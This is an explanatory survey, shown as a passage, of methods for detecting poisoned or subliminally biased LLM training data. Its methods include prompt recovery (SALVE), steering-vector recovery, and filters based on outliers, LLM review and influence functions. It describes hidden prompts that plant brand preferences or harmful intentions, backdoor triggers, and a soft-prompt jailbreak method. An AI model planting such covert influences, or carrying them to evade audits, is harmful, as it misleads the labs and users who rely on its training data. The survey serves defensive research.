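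Results were weaker for telling secret harm from secret friendship. Qwen's base model reached 0.77 on Olmo's answers. Olmo's base model reached 0.68 on Qwen's answers, no better than Olmo's chat model did with the real prompts. The models in both families have 7 billion parameters, and nobody knows yet whether the result extends to the large commercial models a supplier would probably use.

Amram speculates that base models from different developers may resemble each other more than the chat models built from them do, because they learn the same task from similar text. The signal itself might come from that shared text. A model that must hide a harmful goal may borrow the style of characters it has read about, and one told to express a preference for owls in a list of numbers may favour numbers that are common in a field guide to owls. This would also help explain why a different model can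 detect a preference in text even though training on that text would barely instil it. A faint shared component adds up over many answers when the lab is only summing scores, but may still be too faint to change a student's behaviour.

### How much depends on the descriptions

The lab writes its descriptions without having seen the prompt. Several of Amram's checks show which kinds of mistake it can afford.

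Paraphrasing the description of a suspected prompt does little harm. With three rewordings of the owl and train descriptions, one of them a single sentence naming the assistant's favourite, the AUC on the original prose answers stayed between 0.87 and 1.00 at 30 answers. The attacker's prompt mattered more. When Amram generated new answers from prompts that expressed only a fascination with owls or trains, or that only named a favourite, and scored them with the original descriptions, the AUC dropped to between 0.59 and 0.77. A mild prompt leaves a weaker signal in the answers, and a better description may not recover it.

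Overly broad descriptions sometimes worked. On Olmo's number lists, a description of an owl-loving assistant separated owl lists from train lists with an AUC of 0.91 in this run. A bird-loving description gave 0.85, and animal-loving and dog-loving descriptions gave 0.72 to 0.73. "Favours a firm in this industry" might therefore partly substitute for "favours Company A". On prose, though, descriptions naming any animal did about as well as the right one, so the score was little help in identifying the animal.

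Amram looked into this further by scoring each pair of generators with descriptions meant for a different pair. The result for the secret intention to harm was fairly specific to its own description, since the animal descriptions separated those answers from answers with no hidden prompt at close to chance. But descriptions of an assistant that loves eagles or trains separated the owl answers from answers with no hidden prompt about as well as the owl description did. If the lab compared "favours Company A" only with "no hidden instruction", it could therefore get a high score from answers that favour Company B. It has to compare the two companies directly, and it could add a decoy, such as a firm in an unrelated business, to see whether that scores just as well.

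A lab with no suspected prompt could test for a hidden intention in general. Amram wrote a description for this, which said that the assistant has a hidden intention but no opportunity to act on it. It separated the secret-harm answers from answers with no hidden prompt as well as the specific description had, with an AUC of 0.95. But it also separated the owl-loving answers from those with no hidden prompt, with an AUC of 1.00, as had happened when the generating model did the scoring. When Amram compared the two sets directly, the owl answers fit the description better almost every time. The score again mostly reflected the presence of some system prompt, so the test might also flag a supplier that had told its model to write in short paragraphs.

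Naming the kind of intention helped only somewhat. Contrasting a "hidden harmful intention" with a "hidden benevolent intention" separated secret harm from secret friendship with an AUC of 0.56 for Olmo and 0.79 for Qwen. Shorter wording raised these to 0.61 and 0.88.

### The same test in disputed authorship

Historians and linguists have long faced a version of this problem with human suspects. In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the *Federalist* papers, 77 anonymous newspaper essays supporting the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison were each later credited with the same twelve. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, settled the dispute by comparing how probable each essay's word counts would be if Hamilton had written it and if Madison had.

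They avoided words such as "war", whose frequency depends on the topic, and relied mainly on small words that writers choose without much thought. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, Madison about once in six thousand. To show how the evidence combines, they suppose that Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times. A 2,000-word essay that contains it four times then has a probability of 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote it and 0.0153 if Madison did, which is evidence of about 10 to 1 for Madison. Treating the words as independent, they added up the logarithms of these ratios over 30 words and applied Bayes' theorem:

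$$\text{final log odds} = \text{initial log odds} + \text{log-likelihood ratio}$$

The initial odds are what the investigator believed before counting anything. In the example, someone who started at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should still favour him by about 100 to 1. The lab's rumours about Company A and Company B belong in the initial odds. Keeping them separate from the evidence in the text lets others see how much of the conclusion comes from that evidence.

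The odds favored Madison for all twelve essays, by about 210 to 1 in the weakest case. The size of the odds depended heavily on the statistical assumptions. For essay 51, replacing one standard formula for word counts with another multiplied the odds by about 100,000, though both formulas favored Madison. The method also assigned all 98 texts of known authorship to the right man, which is better evidence that it works than any of the enormous odds.

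Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2025), in *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models*, trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small early language model, on the known writings of each candidate. They then attributed each disputed text to the candidate whose copy predicted it best. On four collections of blogs, news and film reviews with 13 to 62 candidates each, the method was right 88.1% of the time on average. In the hardest collection, which had 50 journalists, the top choice was correct for 74.9% of texts, but the true author was among the top five for 94%, which supports using such scores to draw up a shortlist. Nouns and other content words were more informative than the small words Mosteller and Wallace relied on.

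The lab has no samples of the suspects' writing, only a guess at what a prompt said. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only one example of a suspect's writing. A chat model rewrites a text in a neutral style, and the method measures how well a base model can restore the original after seeing the example. The paper's results on deciding whether two texts share an author are similar to Amram's on prompts. Using log-probabilities from a 24-billion-parameter model gave an average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs up to 100%, of 74.9%. The better of two methods that asked a model of that size whether the authors matched reached 57.3%.

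### When the true prompt is not on the list

Mosteller and Wallace could consider only Hamilton and Madison because the historical record had already ruled out everyone else. Their method therefore couldn't attribute text to a third writer, though one may have supplied part of essay 20. The odds for that essay, which Hamilton and Madison wrote jointly, were unusually weak. Madison's notes suggest that he borrowed much of it from other writers, possibly Sir William Temple, and Mosteller and Wallace wondered whether Temple's words had weakened the odds.

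Amram's has the same gap. Picking the highest total always produces a name, and simple algebra shows which one. Let $r$ be the true distribution of the answers, from a prompt that nobody suspects, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the base model's distributions under the two descriptions. The average score per answer is

$$\mathbb{E}_r[\Lambda_{AB}] = D(r \,\|\, p_B) - D(r \,\|\, p_A),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Company A wins if its description is the closer of the two to the truth, however far away both are. More text makes the mistake look more certain. If the Company A description leads by 0.1 per answer on average, 100 answers give a total of 10, or nominal odds of 22,000 to 1 against Company B, when some Company C was responsible.

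Researchers in authorship attribution call the task closed-set when the true author is certain to be among the candidates and open-set when that isn't certain. On a collection of English fan fiction, the best model from Miralles-González and colleagues was right 89% of the time in the closed-set task and 76% in the open-set one. In the open-set task, the answer was "none of these" if even the best candidate scored below a threshold. They chose the threshold using texts whose authorship they knew. The lab could do the same only if it had poisoned answers of known origin.

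Another remedy is to test each suspect on its own instead of comparing suspects. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes a test of whether a given model wrote a text, without specifying who or what else might have written it. The test relies on the fact that a model's own text has a predictable average surprisal (a measure of improbability) under that model. This suits a lab that suspects a particular model. It is harder to apply to Amram's descriptions, because no base model wrote the answers, and even the right description may not produce the expected surprisal.

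A third approach requires a suspect to beat a neutral reference as well as the other suspects. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) used it to identify model families rather than prompts. They adapted one base model separately to text from GPT, Claude and Gemini, and rejected a text if none of the three versions predicted it better than the unadapted model. They also tested the rule on text from Falcon3 and Granite, which are outside these families and have no reported training on their output. The rule rejected 68% of Falcon3's texts and 75% of Granite's, and wrongly assigned the rest to one of the three families.

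It rejected almost none of the texts from seven recent models by DeepSeek and other developers, which were not on the list either. For instance, it matched 91% of the texts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have learned from GPT's output or may only write similarly, and no public record shows which.

For prompts, the equivalent rule would be to name a suspect only if the answers fit its description better than the bland one. Amram's checks suggest that this rule would make many mistakes, since the owl answers fit the train description better than clean answers did. If the list had contained trains but not owls, the rule could have wrongly named trains.

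## Recovering the hidden prompt with no suspect in mind

If the true prompt isn't on the lab's list, the lab could search all possible prompts for the one that best explains the 10,000 answers. In September 2026 Hu and colleagues showed that, under ideal conditions, the best-fitting prompt is the one the attacker used. They also built a method, called SALVE, for finding it.

### Why the true prompt fits best

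Let $s^*$ be the generating prompt and $s$ any system prompt the lab might try. The loss of $s$ is the average negative log-probability of the answers when $s$ is in place:

$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)}\big[-\log p(y \mid x, s)\big]$$

A lower loss means a better fit. Adding and subtracting $\log p(y \mid x, s^*)$ inside the brackets splits the loss into two parts:

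$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\, D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

The first part, the entropy $H$, measures how unpredictable the model's answers are under the true prompt. It doesn't depend on the lab's choice of prompt, $s$. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero when $s = s^*$, so no prompt can have a lower loss than the true one.

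Suppose a model can reply to a query only with an odd or an even number, and the true prompt makes it choose odd 70% of the time. The losses of three prompts are then:

| Prompt | Probability of an odd number | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| True | 0.7 | 0.611 |
| Exaggerated | 0.9 | 0.765 |

The exaggerated prompt fits worse than no prompt because it assigns far too little probability to the even replies, which make up 30% of the data. A prompt therefore scores better in the search when its influence has the right strength as well as the right direction.

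Another prompt could tie with the true one only if it gave every possible answer exactly the same probability as the true one does. To rule this out, Hu and colleagues extend a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues, which holds that two different inputs almost never leave a language model in the same internal state. The theorem treats a model's weights as exact real numbers, but computers round them. It also doesn't set a minimum on how much the effects of two prompts must differ. "You love owls" and "You adore owls" must produce different probabilities somewhere, but the lab might need an enormous amount of text to tell them apart. In practice, there is more hope of recovering a prompt's meaning than its wording.

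### What happens when the conditions fail

The proof assumes that the lab searches with the same model that wrote the answers. If the lab uses a different model, the search favours whichever prompt brings that model's probabilities closest to the original model's. That prompt may partly describe the original model's general habits, such as writing short paragraphs, and the true prompt may not be the best fit.

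The proof also assumes unlimited data. With a small sample, the wrong prompt can fit better by chance. In the example, ten replies include nine or more odd numbers about 15% of the time, and the exaggerated prompt then fits better than the true one. Searching a huge number of prompts makes this error more likely, because there are more wrong prompts that could fit well by chance.

A third assumption is that the attacker sampled at temperature 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the model in the example would choose odd about 84% of the time instead of 70%. The exaggerated prompt would then have a lower loss (0.446) than the true prompt (0.488), so the lab would infer a stronger instruction than the attacker gave.

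Finally, the search may recover a prompt that forbids what a filter actually removed. Amram's word filter deleted 48% of the prose from the owl-loving model. If the true prompt were extended to forbid any mention of owls, without changing the relative probabilities of the surviving answers, each of them would become about 1.9 times as probable, so the search would rank the extended prompt above the true one. This error is fairly harmless for the lab, since the recovered prompt would still mention owls.

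In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues searched with the model that had written the data and sampled at temperature 1, but the other conditions didn't hold. They had 10,000 number lists per animal and kept only correctly formatted ones. They also used default settings that exclude less probable tokens and penalise repetition, so the sampled tokens didn't quite follow the model's probabilities. The search still found the right animal in most runs, so it seems able to recover the gist of a prompt despite modest violations of the conditions.

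### From a soft prompt to a readable one

A best prompt exists, but it is hard to find. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{150}$ possible prompts of 30 tokens, roughly the length of the owl prompt.

SALVE, short for Search-Aided Latent Verbalization, starts with an easier problem than finding the prompt's text. A model converts each token of a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. SALVE puts a soft prompt where the system prompt would go, made up of 128 embeddings that don't have to match any real tokens. Gradient descent can adjust the numbers in small steps to lower the loss, while the model's weights stay fixed. Hu and colleagues used 2,500 steps for each soft prompt.

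The soft prompt fits the data but is unreadable to people. SALVE leaves it in place and asks the model to repeat its instructions, for example with "Reply with your system prompt in double quotes and nothing else." The experimenters also supply the first characters of the reply, such as the opening quotation mark, and let the model continue. Researchers don't yet have a good explanation for why models can put soft prompts into words, but even a model with 1 billion parameters could do it.

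The model often replies with a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant", or merely repeats the request. SALVE therefore builds the description one sentence at a time, in a procedure called beam search:

1. Starting from the four best partial descriptions so far, it asks the model for 16 possible next sentences for each.
2. It uses each of the 64 longer descriptions as an ordinary system prompt, without the soft prompt, and measures the loss on a fixed set of 256 training examples.
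3. It keeps the four with the lowest loss and repeats the process, for up to 12 rounds.

At the end, it returns the description with the lowest loss from any round. This works because the loss of the first few sentences predicts the loss of the whole well. One run takes about an hour and a half on a single A100, a common data-centre chip, so a lab could easily run dozens.

SALVE builds on LARGO, a method Li and colleagues devised in 2025 to write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Like SALVE, LARGO trains a soft prompt and has the model describe it, but it then uses the description as the starting point for another soft prompt, where SALVE uses a beam search. In the comparison with SALVE, LARGO ran this cycle 13 times.

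### Eighteen animals out of twenty

Hu and colleagues tested each search method on four sets of number lists, running it five times per set. Qwen had written each set under a prompt to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. SALVE recovered a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs and LARGO did so in 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seven other methods, none of which puts a soft prompt into words, never recovered a prompt that named the right animal.

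The table gives average losses on lists that the searches had not used. The last column shows how often Qwen named the target animal as its favourite when given the prompt.

| Prompt | Loss | Runs naming the animal | Target animal named as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prompt | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| LARGO | 0.445 | 17 of 20 | 80% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
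| Empty prompt | 0.523 | – | 4% |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |

SALVE's prompts close about three quarters of the gap in loss between the empty prompt and the true one. GBDA, which adjusts a probability distribution over real tokens, closes almost as much, but its prompts are gibberish and barely affect which animal Qwen prefers. A low loss is therefore not enough to show that a recovered prompt contains the planted influence. The lab should also test how the prompt affects a model's behavior.

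In OPRO, a chat model, here GPT-5.4-mini, reads samples of the data, proposes prompts, receives their losses and tries again. It suggested that the cat lists came from "a strict numeric puzzle solver", a prompt that fits the lists worse than no prompt. When the true prompt was to use only the digits 6 and 7, OPRO found the instruction in all five runs. It failed on the animals because a reader can see nothing about them in the lists, and it would probably fail on answers as bland as the supplier's for the same reason.

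Some failures produced a plausible wrong answer. LARGO's best-fitting prompt for the owl data described an assistant inspired by the beauty and elegance of cats. If the lab had run the search only once and got this result, it might have investigated Company B. In this experiment SALVE named the owl in all five runs and LARGO did in two, but a lab using either method should repeat the search and check whether the runs agree.

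SALVE's descriptions fit well despite their different wording, so paraphrases of a prompt must leave similar traces in number lists, even if prompts on related subjects do not. Otherwise, a search would gain nothing from getting close to the true prompt's meaning. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that the link between a prompt and its numbers is largely accidental, so that a tiger prompt and a lion prompt need not produce similar lists. They found that adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student made the transfer of preferences 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

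### Poisoned data that doesn't change the student

The usual way to test a dataset is to train a model on it and see what changes. Hu and colleagues trained four student models this way and compared the results with SALVE's. Two of the students, both Llama models, showed very little change in their favourite animal, yet SALVE still reliably recovered prompts naming the animal from their data. A search might therefore find a preference for Company A that a trained model doesn't show. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) instead look for hidden traits in the weights of trained students, which works only if the students have picked up the trait.

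Hu and colleagues suspected that the usual training recipe makes it hard for a student to learn anything resembling a new system prompt. They added 16 random tokens or a few emojis to the student's system prompt, in both training and testing. In a separate experiment, they trained only the table that converts tokens into embeddings. Either change made the Llama students pick up the preference. The lab might therefore find the answers harmless in its own tests, then sell a model to a customer who brings out the preference by training the model further on the same answers.

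### Diluted data

An attacker may poison only part of a delivery. Hu and colleagues tested this by replacing a growing share of the 10,000 lists with clean ones, generated either by a random number generator or by Qwen without a hidden prompt. They ran SALVE four times on each mixture, and fewer runs identified the animal as the share of clean lists rose. SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same share of poisoned lists at which students began to prefer it, so it was no more sensitive to diluted poison than training a student would have been.

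A short calculation suggests why. Let $f$ be the share of lists written under the owl prompt, and let $p_*$ and $p_0$ be the model's distributions with and without it. If the remaining lists come from the same model without a prompt, the owl prompt has a lower loss than the empty one only when

$$f\, D(p_* \,\|\, p_0) > (1 - f)\, D(p_0 \,\|\, p_*).$$

If the two divergences are equal, the owl prompt scores best only when it produced more than half of the lists. A milder prompt, such as "You quite like owls", can score best at a lower share because it fits the clean lists better. As poisoned lists become rarer, the best single description of the data gets closer to a description of clean data.

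If 500 of the supplier's 10,000 answers favour Company A, a search over the whole delivery could easily miss them. The lab would do better to search groups of answers separately, such as those about business purchases. But to form useful groups, it needs some idea of where the attacker would have put the poison.

### Reading preference data with a different model

The lab doesn't know which model wrote the answers, so the most relevant tests for it use one model to leave the traces and another to look for them. Hu and colleagues ran such a test on preference data. They used logit-linear selection, which picks existing response pairs that lean towards a prompt, to choose 25,000 pairs from a public dataset of 740,000. They scored the pairs with a small OLMo model, once with a prompt to agree with the user about everything and once with a prompt to be an evil AI that wants humans to suffer.

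They then searched each set with the OLMo model and four others, including a Llama, a Qwen and a larger OLMo. The proof doesn't cover this case, because the models differ and nobody generated the responses under the hidden prompt. But SALVE only needs a training objective to minimise, so it used the loss labs use to train on preference pairs.

An AI auditor read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about what the data would do to a model, and a judge checked whether any matched the true trait. Over 15 runs per trait, the guesses matched 62% of the time for the agreeable assistant and 74% for the evil one. On 25,000 pairs chosen at random, the rates were almost always zero. The one clear exception was a run that returned an empty prompt. The auditor still guessed excessive agreeableness four times out of ten, probably because it is a common fault in chat models, so some of the success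 on agreeableness may be guesswork.

Individual runs varied a lot. On the agreeable data, the larger OLMo model's prompts got the maximum score all three times, while Qwen's scored 0.9, 0 and 0. One prompt from the model that had selected the pairs asked for mean replies. The beam search mattered more here than for the animals. On the evil data, LARGO's best setting scored 42%, and picking the best of many complete descriptions scored 44%.

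The success across models is encouraging but may not extend to the lab's case. Logit-linear selection produces effects that can pass to different models, and the traits were broad ones that many models can describe. In the experiments with number lists, the model that searched was always the one that had written them. Amram's work is still the closest evidence for prose that one model writes under a subtle commercial instruction and another model searches, but its method needed a list of suspects.

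### When the attacker used no prompt

An attacker can also influence a model without instructions by using a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations as it writes to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Data from a steered model has no true prompt to recover, so SALVE can only look for a prompt with a similar effect. In 108 runs over nine animals and three models, it named the right animal 22 times, 14 of them with Qwen. In another 36 runs, the beam search tried a description that named the animal but chose one that fit better. Hu and colleagues suggest that a prompt often can't express everything that steering does to the data.

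In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) searched for the steering vector itself. They trained vectors to make four small models say things such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", then had the steered models write number lists. To recover a vector, they froze a clean copy of the model and trained one new vector to make 10,000 of these lists more probable, without using any information about the original vector. The recovered vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the originals, while vectors trained on lists from unsteered models were nearly unrelated to them.

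To put a recovered vector into words, the researchers added it to the model at increasing strengths and asked neutral questions such as "Who are you?" GPT-4o then read the replies and guessed what the vector meant. With the Obama vector, the model repeated the false claim word for word. With a vector trained on "I hate immigrants", it expressed hatred of Chinese people. This matched the hostility but not the target, and would have misled an investigator trying to learn whom the attacker meant to harm.

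This method has a narrow scope. Morgulis and Hewitt report that it failed in preliminary tests on data from prompted models, and Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector on such data. The second failure is somewhat surprising, because *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* argues that a system prompt often acts much like a steering vector. That paper also finds that students learn a steered teacher's vector even when the trait never shows in their answers, which fits SALVE's success with the Llama data. For now, a lab that doesn't know how the attacker influenced the model would have to try both kinds of search.

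It would also need a lot of text. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of recovering known vectors from the same lists. Training on the steered model's full probabilities for every next token recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists. Training only on the tokens the model produced was much less accurate, even with tens of thousands of lists.

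They attribute the gap to differences in how strongly each part of the vector affects the text. Let $\lambda$ measure how much a small push in one direction changes the model's next-token probabilities, and let $N$ be the number of tokens in the data. As training goes on, the random error in that direction grows towards $1/(N\lambda)$. Directions with little effect on the lists have a small $\lambda$ and so a large error, and a vector for owls may lie partly in them. More training on the same lists eventually makes the estimate worse. With 500 lists, the estimate was best after 100 updates, and after 1,000 its error was 2.8 times that of a vector of zeros.

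The delivered text gives the lab only the chosen tokens, not the probabilities behind them. However, the supplier might let the lab query its model. In these experiments, sampling new replies to the same 500 requests reduced the error as much as adding new requests did, so the lab could ask the model the same few hundred questions repeatedly. But a dishonest supplier could remove the influence before granting access.

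### What the lab would get back

Suppose the lab runs SALVE on the 10,000 answers and gets a description of a friendly adviser who believes Company A offers the best value. Before acting on this description, the lab has to consider what else could have produced it.

The recovered prompt may reflect the model that did the search as much as the data. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues ran SALVE on 317 harmful examples written in a secret code. When they used a model that they had first taught the code, at least one run in every setting returned a prompt that gave harmful instructions or referred to harmful topics. The prompts from a model that didn't know the code were generic in all but one case. A Gemma model that knew the code often returned promises to refuse harmful requests, probably because of its safety training. A model trained to avoid recommending brands might likewise describe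 the supplier's answers as carefully neutral.

The lab also needs the weights of the model it searches with, because gradient descent has to run through the whole model. If the supplier used a commercial model available only over the internet, the lab would have to search with a different one, and the proof would no longer apply.

Some details in the recovered prompt may be invented. One prompt recovered from the agreeable data described the assistant as very judgmental about carbs, and one from randomly chosen pairs described a moderately skilled programmer in a coding interview. The way the pairs were selected doesn't explain either detail. A company name could be invented too, especially if it appeared often in the searching model's training data. The lab can test this by replacing "Company A" with "Company B" in the recovered prompt and comparing the two losses on answers that the search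 didn't use. If the losses are about the same, the data doesn't support the name.

A single prompt may also capture only the strongest effect in a dataset. If the supplier told its model to write short, cheerful answers and to favour Company A, the style would affect almost every token and the preference very few. The search might then return a description of a cheerful assistant, and the lab could wrongly conclude that the data was clean. Hu and colleagues suggest splitting the data into parts and finding a prompt for each, but they haven't tested this. They also haven't tested SALVE on datasets with unintended effects, so its performance on ordinary commercial data is unknown.

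Even a correct description identifies only an aim, which many parties could share. If the lab later found an actual prompt on the supplier's server, it could learn more by checking whether that prompt fits the answers better than SALVE's description does, as the true prompts did in the animal experiment.

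## Finding poisoned samples without knowing the attacker

A recovered prompt describes a whole dataset, so it doesn't tell the lab which of the 10,000 answers to remove. A blind filter scores how suspicious each answer looks, and the lab discards those that score above a threshold. The filter has no attacker's prompt to compare the answers with, so it has to rely on how an answer differs from ordinary text or from the rest of the delivery, on what a reader finds odd, or on how training on the answer affects a model.

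### Unusual words and outliers

The simplest filter counts words. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) divided each word's count in the suspect data by its count in a reference dataset and flagged samples containing words with very high ratios. In a standard backdoor dataset, where some samples contained the made-up word "BadMagick", this caught every poisoned sample with no false alarms. When the poisoned samples were answers meant to make a model favour a country, a religion or a politician without mentioning it, the filter flagged only 4.1% to 5.1% of them, compared with 3.6% of clean samples, and mostly because of details such as code formatting. Using a clean version of the same dataset as the reference barely helped.

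The lab could also search for the names of likely beneficiaries, but the supplier's prompt told the model never to name Company A. Deleting a name also may not remove the preference. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, trained students to imitate a teacher's output probabilities, but left the name of a commercial entity out of the training objective. The students' probability for the missing name still rose to 0.40 on average, a roughly 2,500-fold increase. The teacher had also raised the probability of words that the model represents similarly to the name, and training on those words raised the name's probability too. Finished text contains less of this signal than a teacher's full probabilities do, so the effect on the lab's model would probably be weaker.

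A more general approach converts each sample into an embedding and looks for samples that lie apart from the others. Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, finds the direction $v$ in which the embeddings vary most. If $h_i$ is the embedding of sample $i$ and $\bar{h}$ is the average embedding, the score is

$$\tau_i = \langle h_i - \bar{h},\, v \rangle^2,$$

and the lab removes the samples with the highest scores. To see why this can work, suppose that a share $f$ of the samples is poisoned and that poisoning shifts the average embedding by $\delta$. The shift adds $f(1-f)\,\|\delta\|^2$ to the variance in its own direction. If that is more than the ordinary variation in the data, $v$ points along the shift, and when poison is rare the poisoned samples get the highest scores.

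Activation clustering, also from 2018, divides the samples that share a label into two groups and checks how cleanly the groups separate. Gao, Peng and colleagues point out in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* that both activation clustering and spectral signatures work only for classification, where every sample has one of a few labels. Spectral signatures also requires the share of poisoned samples to set its threshold. The supplier's answers have no labels, and the lab doesn't know what share is poisoned.

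A more basic problem is that the added variance in the formula is zero when $f = 1$. If the supplier's model wrote all 10,000 answers under the Company A prompt, the prompt doesn't make any of them stand out from the rest. The lab could mix in clean answers from elsewhere, but the filter might then detect other differences between the two sources, such as typical answer length.

This may partly explain why both methods failed in the tests by Draganov and colleagues, whose main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned samples. They filtered the data, trained GPT-4.1 Mini on what remained and asked it for its favourites. When they filtered with spectral signatures, the model named the planted favourite in 36% to 78% of its replies, depending on the aim, the same range as when they removed a tenth of the samples at random. When they filtered with activation clustering, the range was 30% to 64%.

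### Review by a language model

The lab's staff did not read all 10,000 answers, but a language model can. In another test, Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini look through 1,000 samples for suspicious themes and remove every sample that matched one. It removed at most 1.2% of the poisoned answers, but 7.8% of the answers in a clean dataset. They then told GPT-5.1-mini the aim, the method and which model had written the answers, and gave it examples of what to look for. It still removed only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned answers, and student models trained on the rest picked up the preference.

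An earlier filter had already removed answers that visibly referred to the aim, so the reviewer had little left to find. A stronger model might find more, and Draganov and colleagues did not formally test human reviewers. But the supplier's answers would be about as hard to review, since a careful attacker would also check them for visible references before delivery.

The informed reviewer did well when the poison had a meaning it could read. In a dataset built around Israeli dishes, it caught every poisoned sample, while counting words had caught none. In two other tests, GPT-5 received the codebook for a code hidden in some answers. Each time, it removed all 1,035 coded answers and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

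Number lists contain even fewer clues for a reader. Hadley and Gultepe recount that the researchers who discovered subliminal learning asked other models to judge the lists and placed lists in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait. Neither approach identified the trait.

### How a sample affects training

A poisoned sample that reads like any other may still affect a model differently during training. Telltale, a detector by Gao and colleagues, uses this difference. It trains a model on the suspect data and records the loss on every sample after each pass. It then takes the part of the record after training has settled, breaks it down into frequencies, and groups samples with similar patterns. Poisoned samples form a separate group because the model is learning two tasks, the ordinary one and the response to a trigger. In tests on images, audio and text, Telltale found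 at least 95.52% of poisoned samples and wrongly flagged at most 0.61% of clean ones.

Telltale needs no clean data and no estimate of the share of poison, so it is one of the least demanding filters. But it assumes that the model learns different things from clean and poisoned samples, and all these tests used backdoors. If every answer in the delivery has the same slight preference for Company A, the samples may form only one group, and Telltale would classify the dataset as clean.

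A more direct approach estimates what each sample did to the model. Let $L(z)$ be the loss on a training sample $z$, and let $H$ be the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction around the trained weights. Removing $z$ from a dataset of $N$ samples would move the weights by about $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. The loss on a test question $q$ would then change by about

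$$I(z, q) = \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

This is the influence of $z$ on $q$. If it is positive, the model would do worse on $q$ without $z$, so the sample helped. With this formula, the lab doesn't have to retrain the model once for every sample. Inverting $H$ exactly is impractical for a language model, but researchers at Anthropic have developed a usable approximation.

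### Comparing influence before and after a change of meaning

Good training samples also have high influence, so high influence alone doesn't show that a sample is poisoned. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2026) therefore examines how a sample's influence changes when the meaning of the test question changes.

In Li's main experiment, the attacker plants a trigger in 1,000 of the 50,000 training samples by replacing a person's name with "James Bond" and labeling the sample "positive" whatever the text says. A model trained on this data tends to classify any text that mentions James Bond as positive.

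Suppose the lab puts "Not:" in front of a test sentence that praises a film. An ordinary favourable review in the training data helped the model give the right answer before the change and should push it towards the wrong one afterwards, so its influence should change sign. A poisoned review taught the model to respond to the name, which is still in the sentence, so its influence should stay strong and keep its sign. Writing $q'$ for the changed question, Li expects

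$$I(z, q') \approx -I(z, q) \ \text{ for a clean sample}, \qquad I(z, q') \approx I(z, q) \ \text{ for a poisoned one}.$$

The first version of the detector averaged the influence over 100 test samples and used one change of meaning. It flagged 653 training samples, of which 23, or 3.5%, were poisoned. That is hardly better than chance, since 3.3% of the samples were poisoned in the dataset Li later used to compare the versions. Li had also picked the test samples with the most trigger words, which a lab couldn't do without knowing the trigger.

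The later version uses six changes of three kinds. Some replace or negate words, some rephrase the sentence, and some alter its grammar. A variance rule flags samples whose influence differs most across the six changes, and a voting rule flags samples that look suspicious under several kinds of change. Li tested both with T5-small, a small language model, on 1,000 samples from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The table gives the share of poisoned samples that each version caught (recall) and the share of flagged samples that were really poisoned (precision):

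| Version | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change | 100% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Six changes, variance rule | 100% | 66% | 79.5% |
| Six changes, voting rule | 91% | 100% | 95.2% |

Li set the thresholds using two kinds of change, tested on the third, and got an average F1 score of 86%. Scoring 1,000 samples under all six changes took less than four hours on one A100 chip.

These are good results for a filter that doesn't know the trigger, but it is unclear why the variance rule works. Li's original argument was that a poisoned sample's influence stays the same when the meaning changes, whereas the variance rule looks for samples whose influence changes most. Two of the six changes, paraphrasing and reordering clauses, don't reverse the meaning. By that argument, then, a clean sample's influence should flip under some changes and not others, so clean samples should have the higher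 variance. Li suggests that the changes interact with the trigger in different ways, but doesn't test this. One of the voting rule's figures also looks wrong. Catching 91% of 33 poisoned samples with no false alarms would make 99.7% of all verdicts correct, but Li reports 95.0%.

The detector was weaker on other material. Li poisoned 1% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so that a model would answer "James Bond always wins" when a problem contained the trigger. With one change of meaning, 6 of the 10 most suspicious samples were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. Removing those 100 and retraining still stopped the behaviour completely. This is surprising because GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so around 60 poisoned ones should have remained. Perhaps the filter found the poisoned samples that had the most effect, but Li doesn't report removing a random 15 for comparison.

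The six-change version needed too much memory on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, so Li set a simple threshold on influence instead. This caught every poisoned sample, with a precision of 5.9%. Since 5% of the data was poisoned, the filter must have flagged about 85% of the data.

### What the detector assumes about the attack

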